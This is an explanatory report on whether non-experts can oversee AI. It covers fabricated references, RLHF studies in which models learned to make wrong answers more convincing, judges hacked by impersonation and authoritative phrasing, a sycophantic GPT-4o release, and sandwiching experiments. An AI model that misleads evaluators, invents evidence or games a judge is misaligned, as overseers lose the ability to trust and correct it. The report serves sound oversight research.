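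P(fake | unfamiliar) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

An estimated 0.39% of arXiv references in August 2025 were invented. At that rate, a reference the reader doesn't recognize has only a 0.8% chance of being invented if the reader knows half of the real references, and about a 7% chance if the reader knows 95% of them. The chance reaches 80% only if the reader knows 99.9% of them, and hardly anyone knows a whole field that well.

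People know their own publications well, which helps explain how Guillaume Cabanac caught an invented reference to his work. Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received an automatic notification that a dentistry journal had cited him. He told Naddaf and Quill that he couldn't recognise his own reference. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference placed it in *Nature*, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. He reported the problem, and the journal corrected the paper in March 2026. One of the paper's authors said that ChatGPT had helped find references, that the authors had independently verified all of them, and that this one had slipped in during drafting.

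The person best able to recognise a fake reference will often never see it. The dentistry journal's reviewers had little reason to know Cabanac's work, and without the notification he would have had little reason to read a dentistry paper. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, learned that an article had falsely cited her only when the journal's editor told her and five other scholars. She suspects that most such references are never discovered, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

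Experts can also spot suspicious details that look ordinary to outsiders. In *Testing Our Foundations*, computing education researchers noticed that one supposed author's name was a garbled version of a well-known colleague's, and they found no record of the three listed authors publishing together. But they were already searching for fakes, so they might not have noticed the name while reviewing a paper.

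Familiar names may also make reviewers more likely to trust an invented reference. Zhao and colleagues report that when invented references on arXiv named real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references. People in a field are most likely to know names like these, and Ansari argues that familiar names lead reviewers to assume a reference is valid. By contrast, Sakai and colleagues suggest that only readers whose expertise closely matches the cited work may notice a fake. Neither Ansari nor Sakai and colleagues tested their claim, but both claims could be right. A reviewer who knows the leading researchers but not all their work could trust a fake reference because of the names, without recognising that the paper doesn't exist.

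Topaz's own experience suggests that not every miss is due to ignorance or neglect. He told 林 that he had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Because he studies AI and knew that chatbots invent references, he checked every one. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor queried a reference that the chatbot had made up. Topaz's account doesn't make clear whether he overlooked it or the chatbot added it after his last check. If the chatbot added it later, he couldn't have caught it, however knowledgeable and careful he was, because he had checked an earlier version of the text.

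Editorial experience doesn't guarantee that false references are caught either. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial co-written by editors of a higher education journal. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references named non-existent articles or gave the wrong journal or authors. Fabricated references have also reached readers outside academic publishing. Ansari cites the US government's *Make America Healthy Again* report, in which people found fabricated references only after publication, and a government report for which Deloitte Australia had to refund 98,000 Australian dollars.

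None of these studies gave experts and novices the same mix of real and invented references, so they can't establish how much expertise raises the catch rate or whether it also changes the false alarm rate. Researchers' reports of their own checking habits are uncertain too, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, nobody had systematically compared them with actual practice. A useful experiment would have both groups judge a list by eye, to measure how much knowledge helps, and then again with time to look everything up, to test whether knowledge still matters when everyone checks.

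Newer models are changing which references need checking. The latest ones almost never invent a reference, according to Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on Stanford University research. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a wholly fictitious reference, but the references it gave consistently had extra words in the title, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. Published papers will take time to reflect these improvements, because biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, according to Topaz.

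A real reference can still mislead if the cited work doesn't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common than invented references and harder to detect. The overseer can't detect it by searching a catalogue, but has to read the source and understand it well enough to compare it with the claim. Specialists therefore have a greater advantage over beginners than they do in checking whether a reference exists, which both can do almost equally well.

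## Does training on human approval make errors harder to catch?

Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people approve of, so the mistakes an overseer still sees tend to be ones that earlier overseers let through.

Developers usually train language models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is, and how the reward model scores it. Developers want correct answers, but they train on a score that imitates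 hurried human judgment. Companies now combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness and safety alongside whether users like the answer.

### How approval selects for hidden errors

Rewarding approval removes the errors an overseer can see and leaves those in the overseer's blind spots. Take an invented AI whose outputs are 70% correct, 20% crude errors and 10% subtle errors. The overseer approves 90% of the correct outputs, 20% of the crude errors and 80% of the subtle ones. Suppose that each round of training changes the share of each kind of output as follows:

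new share = old share × approval rate / average approval rate

The average approval rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.75. After one round, 84% of outputs are therefore correct, about 5% are crude errors and about 11% are subtle ones. The table continues the calculation and adds an expert who spots half of the subtle errors as easily as the crude ones.

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
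|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on a non-expert's approval** | | | |
| Outputs that are wrong | 30% | 16% | 11% |
| Non-expert's catch rate | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Errors accepted, per 100 outputs | 12.0 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| **Trained on an expert's approval** | | | |
| Outputs that are wrong | 30% | 13% | 7% |
| Expert's catch rate | 70% | 53% | 34% |
| Errors accepted, per 100 outputs | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 |

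Training improves the AI under both expert and non-expert overseers, and fewer errors get past them, but they also catch a smaller share of the errors the AI still makes. The expert ends up with fewer errors than the non-expert. The expert's catch rate also halves, though, because the remaining errors are increasingly ones the expert can't detect.

After the model has been trained for two rounds on the non-expert's approval, an expert who took no part in the training would catch 53% of its errors, twice as many as the non-expert.

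The outcome is worse when the AI cannot find the right answer, because training can then raise approval only by making wrong answers more convincing. Suppose all its answers to some question are wrong, two thirds of them crudely and one third subtly. The non-expert's catch rate falls as before, from 60% to 40% to 27%, while the share of outputs that are wrong and accepted now rises from 40% to 60% to 73%. A falling catch rate alone therefore doesn't show whether training has done harm.

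### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested the idea with human evaluators. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide, too little time to read it all carefully. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a Python program and could write and run their own tests.

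The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

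| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts overall, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts overall, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

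Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely improved. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on the programming task. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

The false acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. They therefore rose because its wrong answers to the same questions had become more convincing, not because it had solved the easy questions and left the hard ones.

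The evaluators didn't try less hard with the trained model. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes with both models, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The programming result is less certain than the reading result because it comes from only ten people and the rise in their error rates was only just significant (p = .049).

The trained models made errors that evaluators' usual checks missed. On the reading task, the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, but the trained model argued consistently. It also invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. On the programming task, one wrong program passed all four tests an evaluator had written,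 but only 26.8% of the tests that came with the problem. After training, wrong programs were also more tangled and contained fewer of the small mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, which is like having an overseer who never misses an error. Correctness then improved, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The study did not compare evaluators of different ability, so it can't show how much expertise would have helped.

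### The dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 article on ICLR's blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the claim that these results came from a standard training pipeline. They inspected the code and found that it withheld essential information during training.

On the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model itself received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it rated 86% to 89% of them as insufficient. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, either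 A or B, about 98% of the time.

The programming task had milder faults. Its code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in much longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and told the reward model which quotations appeared in the passage. This time, accuracy rose from below 50% to about 70%, and reward rose with it.

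In a further run, they kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the choice of model or prompts as well as on the missing text. In *Position*, which Fluri co-supervised, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that studies of AI misalignment often report one configuration without testing how much such choices matter.

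Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this is clear in theory and has happened in deployed products trained on users' reactions. But they object that the experiment provides little evidence of how often, or how strongly, it happens in ordinary training on paid raters' judgments.

The original researchers replied in a statement printed with the critique that the reward model's flaws were deliberate, meant to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that they had never prompted the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for it. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues respond that the published paper mentions neither the shortened inputs nor the reward model's missing passage. They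 add that judges in the earlier research cited as a precedent had help, such as verified quotations.

The critics have the better case about whether the setup was typical. The reward model could not look up any claims in the passage, while even a hurried person can look up one, as the study's own evaluators could. The language model also usually could not work out the right answer, so the experiment resembled the second version of the invented example, where persuasion is the only way to gain approval. The figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points are therefore poor estimates of the effect of ordinary training.

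But the critique does not overturn the finding that people accepted more of these models' wrong answers after training. It also does not show that errors stay easy to catch once the faults are fixed, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people. Nor did they rerun the programming task or the reading task with the task-specific reward. In the first version of the invented example, accuracy rises from 70% to 89% while the overseer's catch rate falls by more than half. The same could have happened with the repaired model, at about 70% accuracy.

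### Tests on newer models

The AI judges in two 2026 experiments saw the whole problem, which avoids the most serious fault in the reading task. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems, judge their own answers and train on the verdicts. The main test discouraged the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept accuracy low. During training, the share of all answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, and the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's pass rate was not inflated.

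When the model could reason before answering, it was right about four times in five, and the judge's pass rate exceeded its true accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main test. This supports the critics' view that training on approval does the most damage when a model can rarely find the right answer.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training, with no second AI to criticise the answers, accuracy rose to about 73%, then fell as the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and had no reason to stop the training.

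By late in training, almost all the model's answers contained text impersonating the judge or another participant, which would probably not fool a person. But the model also learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare a problem flawed, and these tactics could fool people too.

Evidence from conversations and references is less direct. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants trained for user satisfaction, where customers could see a product's price but not its features. When an assistant based on Llama-3-8B had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's own probability estimates suggested that training had mainly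 made it less likely to report the facts, rather than confused about them. The study did not measure whether customers caught these claims.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports that the fabrication rate for references in open-weight models rose from 4.8% before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, to 56.7% after it. A scorer given only surface features of the citations preferred the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. But fabrication did not rise most where Naboulsi predicted the incentive would be strongest, and the models may simply have been following requests for sources. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause.

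Studies disagree about which kind of training makes AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued about politics with 76,977 people. Open-source models became more persuasive when each reply was chosen using a reward model that predicted changes of opinion, but not when they were trained to copy successful conversations. Across the study, methods that increased persuasion also tended to lower factual accuracy. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found instead that training on persuasive examples increased attitude change and that preference optimisation added nothing. Neither study asked people to find errors.

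None of these newer experiments measured how often people caught errors before and after the model was trained on approval. There is now good evidence that approval training makes errors harder for AI judges to catch, but the direct evidence for human overseers still comes mainly from the disputed study.

### Does a more knowledgeable overseer prevent it?

Less capable judges seem to fail sooner. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, so that it could seldom solve a problem itself. The model then learned to exploit it faster. In Zhou's experiment, the smaller judge used in training accepted 65% of the original wrong answers and 91% of those from the trained model. A larger judge from the same family accepted fewer, but its rate still rose from 57% to 77%. Requiring judges from three model families to agree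 also left 55% of the trained model's wrong answers undetected, so the judges missed many of the same errors.

A similar problem appeared in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI says that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, though it had changed several things at once. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none specifically flagged the flattery. OpenAI released the model because trial users liked it, began withdrawing it within days, and called the decision wrong. The experts, who were outside the feedback loop, had noticed something that users' approval did not reveal, but their concern was too vague to outweigh the favourable trial results.

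Zhou's judge made far better use of its knowledge when it worked out its own answer before considering the one it had to check. When told only to recompute the problem, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could still see the other answer. When Zhou used this kind of verdict as the training reward, the judge's false acceptance rate stayed at zero. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. It is therefore a promising safeguard for expert overseers, but little help to those who don't know enough to produce an answer.

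## How can oversight be tested when the AI knows more than the overseer?

To test whether a method helps people catch errors, researchers have to know which answers were wrong. Those answers are hardest to identify on the tasks where overseers most need help. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to judge performance on tasks that call for scalable oversight, so they also struggle to verify that a scalable oversight method works.

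Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts supervise the AI using the oversight method being tested, and the experts score the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules in detail. The non-experts can question the AI or retrain it, but they can't use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts check the result only after the non-experts are convinced that the AI does the task reliably. If the result is poor, the researchers revise the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to mark the work of an AI that outperforms every expert.

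In one proposed test, a group with no medical training would have to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical book. They might ask each question in many ways and accept only answers that the model gave consistently and supported with reasonable evidence. That could still fail, since a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Clinicians would mark the answers at the end, showing how often this happened.

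### The share of the gap recovered

In such an experiment, the difference between experts and novices serves as the measuring instrument. The usual way to express the result is

share of the gap recovered = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

If non-experts score 50% unaided and 62% with the method, and experts score 80%, the method closes 12 points of the 30-point gap, or 40%. A share of zero means the method made no difference, and a negative share means it lowered non-experts' scores.

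When fabrications are rare, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate is a better score than accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, this score was 0.7 for the expert and 0.2 for the novice, so a method that raised the novice to 0.45 would close half the gap.

The share is also much less precise than the three scores it is calculated from. If each score in the first example came from 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval around 40% would run from about 1% to 79%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either way would take around 1,500 answers per group.

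A high share doesn't prove that the non-experts oversaw the AI, either. If the AI scored 62% by itself, they could have recovered 40% of the gap by copying its answers. *Confirmation bias* therefore recommends checking whether a method outperforms simply deferring to the AI.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested a simplified version of the design with a chatbot that was weak by today's standards. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from school to professional level. The other group was short of time rather than knowledge, with five minutes to answer questions from QuALITY about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

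| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap recovered with the model | 55% | 63% |
| Share recovered by copying the best-prompted model | 26% | 41% |

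The shares in the last two rows are calculated from the published scores. Participants who used the model did clearly better than they would have by copying its answers, although copying alone would have produced about half of the MMLU gain and two thirds of the QuALITY gain.

These shares are rough. The expert figure for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score, and if the true figure were 85%, the share recovered would be about 65%. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants in each task because that person scored far higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The exclusion is defensible because the test requires participants who don't outperform the model on their own. But as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, it also makes cases where the model fails to help harder to observe.

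Participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, which was slightly more than their accuracy justified. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time, so an overseer who stopped checking at that point would have accepted a wrong answer almost one time in five. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and there were few ways to check them. They also saw the correct answer after every question, which no overseer of a more capable AI could expect.

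Bowman and colleagues suggest that careful questioning contributed to the gains. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and proposes a simpler explanation: participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. On MMLU, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This is only suggestive, because people probably talk for longer about questions that are harder for both them and the model.

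A short calculation supports the simpler explanation for MMLU. Let k be the share of questions a participant knows and m the model's accuracy on the rest. Someone who defers whenever they don't know will score

k + (1 − k)m

The questions had four options, so an unaided score of 57.2% implies that participants knew about 43% of the answers and guessed the others. If the model was right on 57.2% of the questions they didn't know, participants would score about 76% by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. That is almost exactly what they achieved. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below the actual score. Participants in that task could ask the model for a quotation and find it in the story, so some of them may have caught its errors.

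Participants who answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest outscore the model alone by k(1 − m), which is 18 percentage points for MMLU. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the advantage would shrink to two points, even if participants knew just as much as before. The encouraging 2022 result may therefore have depended on overseers knowing things the AI did not.

### Harder questions and marked errors

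Rein and colleagues (2023) wrote GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to make the gap between experts and other skilled people wide and hard to close. Specialists in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in retrospect. Highly educated people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of over half an hour on each question. Random guessing would give about 25%.

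Uncertainty about expert accuracy affects any result that uses the set. A method that raised non-experts' accuracy to 50% would close 52% of the gap between non-experts and experts by the lower figure for expert accuracy, and 40% by the higher one.

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, between the non-experts and the specialists. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on Diamond, a 198-question subset, in November 2025, and the best current models are stronger still. Non-experts who copied such a model's answers would beat the specialists, so the share recovered would exceed 100% without any oversight. A model that scores 92% on Diamond also gets only about 16 questions wrong, which leaves few errors to catch. Researchers can still use GPQA with weaker models.

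Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that they test only the final answer, whereas a fabrication may be in the middle of an argument. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) provides long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language that very few people speak. Experts either confirmed each solution or marked its specific errors. A researcher can give these solutions to non-experts and measure both their catch rate and their false alarm rate. The marks also show whether someone who rejected a solution found the actual error or objected to something harmless. On some of the collections, experts were still better than the best models of the time at finding the flaws, which a sandwiching experiment requires. Like GPQA, these collections will stop being suitable for such experiments once models overtake the experts.

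### When the gap widens

Testing one overseer with one AI reveals little about what happens when the AI gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied this by having AI models of different strengths play against each other in four games: a debate, a search for a hidden backdoor in code, the party game Mafia, and a war game. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), at a fixed gap in strength, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

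Engels and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. In an even contest, a player who is Δ points weaker than the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(Δ/400))

If the rules of a game favour neither side, the overseer's chance of winning is 50% when both are rated equally, 24% when the AI is rated 200 points higher and 9% when it is rated 400 points higher. The rules can favour the overseer, for example because hiding a lie is harder than spotting one. At a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but between 9% and 14% in the other three games.

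They also examined a ladder of overseers, in which a trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps in ability make each step safer, but every step has to succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of success, five steps will all succeed only 59% of the time. Adding steps therefore helps only if it makes each step safer by enough to offset the extra chances to fail.

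All the overseers in these games were AI models, so the percentages may not apply to people. But the pattern is a reason not to generalize from a single sandwiching result. A method that recovers 60% of the gap when the AI is slightly ahead of the overseer could recover much less when the AI is far ahead.

### When the experts fall behind

The non-experts in these studies mostly lack facts that other people know, so an expert can check whether they ended up with the right ones. An AI that surpasses the experts might instead rely on a pattern that no specialist has noticed, or on an argument too long for anyone to follow. If its answer looks wrong, the overseer has to decide whether the oversight method has failed or they have misunderstood a correct answer, and nobody can settle it for them.

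Experts marking a test of oversight can count only the errors they recognise. Suppose an AI gives 100 wrong answers, of which experts can recognise 80. Non-experts using an oversight method catch 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The experts will credit the method with catching 75% of the errors, though the true figure is 60%. Training the AI on the experts' approval could make this worse by removing the errors they can see. If they could recognise only 40 of 100 wrong answers and the non-experts caught 30 of those, the score would still be 75%, but 70 errors would get through.

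Medicine has an early example of an AI overtaking doctors who might be expected to check it. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that tested MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the benchmark they used, which is based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or doctor starts with a short summary of a case and has to ask another AI for each further detail.

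Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, reached the right diagnosis in 83% of cases. Generalist doctors managed 22% without reference materials and 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*). If the two groups of doctors were comparable, looking things up closed less than a quarter of the gap with the AI. On a set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

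The comparison doesn't show that the AI is better than the best available human judgment. The doctors worked alone, and cases this difficult normally go to specialists or teams, who did not take part (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). The study was also a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*). But Сизов attributes much of the system's accuracy to the strength of the underlying models, so specialists can't count on keeping any lead they have.

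Oversight is already difficult for the generalists on these figures. If their mistakes and the AI's are independent, the AI would be right and the doctor wrong in 53% of the hard cases, and the reverse would be true in 6%. A doctor who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would reject nearly nine correct diagnoses for each wrong one they corrected. A doctor who always deferred would avoid this, but would accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI in 17% of these cases.

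The researchers could still score everyone, because each case came with an established diagnosis. A record of the correct answers can thus replace the experts in a sandwiching experiment. Such records exist wherever later events settle the question, as when share prices show whether a forecast was right. Programs can also mark the answers to some tasks. Elasky and colleagues used coding and logic problems of this kind, but they say it remains to be shown whether their findings carry over to subjects where no such check is possible.

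Researchers can also create a knowledge gap by withholding information, as the five-minute limit did in the QuALITY experiment. Even a leading specialist could be tested this way, by judging an AI's account of a long case file after seeing only a summary, and then grading the same account with the whole file open. None of these substitutes helps with a question whose answer never becomes known, or becomes known too late to act on, such as whether a plan for a new technology will be safe over decades.

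### Relying on a better-informed adviser

Sandwiching does reproduce the overseer's position. Bowman and colleagues argue that their participants were in much the same situation that people will face with more capable models, because they could consult a capable but untrustworthy AI but had no straightforward way to be certain that any decision was correct. Someone in that position has to judge an adviser's reliability without sharing the adviser's knowledge, whether the missing knowledge is in a chemistry textbook or is an idea that no human has had.

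Several of the techniques participants found useful would work equally well for an expert. Participants asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for the answer, so that a confident wrong answer would not sway them. They also put each option to the model separately as true or false, restarting the conversation every time, and looked for inconsistencies. These techniques rely on signs of unreliability that an overseer can spot without knowing the subject, so there is some reason to expect them to remain useful as both the overseer and the AI become more knowledgeable. They are less useful against an AI that is consistently wrong.

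People have had this problem with human advisers for centuries and have not solved it. A business owner who knows no law will usually end up with a worse contract than one who does, no matter how good the lawyer is. But overseers of an AI, unlike a lawyer's client, can wipe its memory and ask the same question twenty times, or train a second AI to criticise the first. Sandwiching experiments can measure how much these methods help.

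Failure in such an experiment is more informative than success. If non-experts can't supervise an AI that specialists still understand, there is little reason to trust the same method with an AI that nobody understands. Success is stronger evidence if the method works in several subjects and with overseers at different levels of knowledge, and if the share of the gap it recovers stays steady as the AI's advantage grows.

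## Can search and checking tools make up for missing knowledge?

An overseer who doesn't know enough to judge an answer can use a search engine, a second AI, or a program that checks references or mathematical proofs. These tools differ in how much they leave for the overseer to judge. An overseer using a search engine still has to choose and interpret sources, while one using a proof checker has little left to judge except whether the proved statement is the intended one.

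### Searching the web

Search results help people tell fabrications from genuine answers, at least on general-knowledge questions. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people in the United States each rated nine chatbot answers: three genuine, three slightly false and three grossly false. One group saw only the questions and answers. A second also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. A third ran the searches themselves, starting from a prewritten query they could edit.

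| Average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 | No search | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slight fabrications | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Gross fabrications | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered ratings of fabrications but not of genuine answers, so people became better at telling them apart rather than just more suspicious. The rating gap between genuine answers and slight fabrications roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Only people who searched for themselves trusted genuine answers more. The two groups' search results were about equally relevant and correct, so the researchers suspect that people discount evidence that an AI offers for its own answer.

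Participants who had search results still rated slight fabrications above the midpoint of the scale on average, although the results included a correct answer about 91% of the time. Finding the information was therefore probably not the main difficulty. People also had to notice that it conflicted with a detail in the chatbot's answer. Participants with search results also rated the AI lower than those without (about 3.3 against 3.55 on a five-point scale), which gives companies a commercial reason not to make checking easy.

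Search helps much less on specialist questions. With unrestricted web access, skilled non-experts answered only 34% of the GPQA questions correctly. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested search on questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 two-option questions each over several weeks. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants were right on 73% to 74% after their research.

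They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. If an AI is right on a share a of two-option questions, an overseer with catch rate H and false alarm rate F has an accuracy of

a(1 − F) + (1 − a)H

This exceeds the AI's accuracy only if H / F is greater than a / (1 − a). If the AI is right 75% of the time, the overseer must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and these participants fell just short. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed nineteen. The hypothetical expert in the 1,000-claim example caught 80% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine claims, a ratio of eight, so that expert could improve on an AI that is right 75% of the time but not on one that is right 95% of the time.

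Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the second wave, where participants received a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research did teach them something. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. That is a mistake if those claims would be true whether or not the answer was right. For example, an answer about a contract dispute might correctly state three rules of law and then apply the wrong one. Confirming the three rules gives no evidence about which one applies, but someone who doesn't know where the difficulty lies can feel they are making progress.

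Half of the participants received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but they were no more accurate than the others. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Ten other people did the task using only web search and were right 73% of the time. The group is too small for a firm comparison, but its scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the AI's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer first may hold back good researchers and help weak ones.

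### Checking whether a reference exists

A reference checker leaves the overseer less to interpret. It searches databases of published work for each entry in a paper's reference list and flags any that it can't find or whose details don't match. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five such tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 problematic, either because they could not verify the work or because details such as the authors or the identifier were wrong.

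| Tool | Catch rate | False alarm rate | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 0.46 |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 0.46 |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 0.48 |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | −0.02 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 0.26 |

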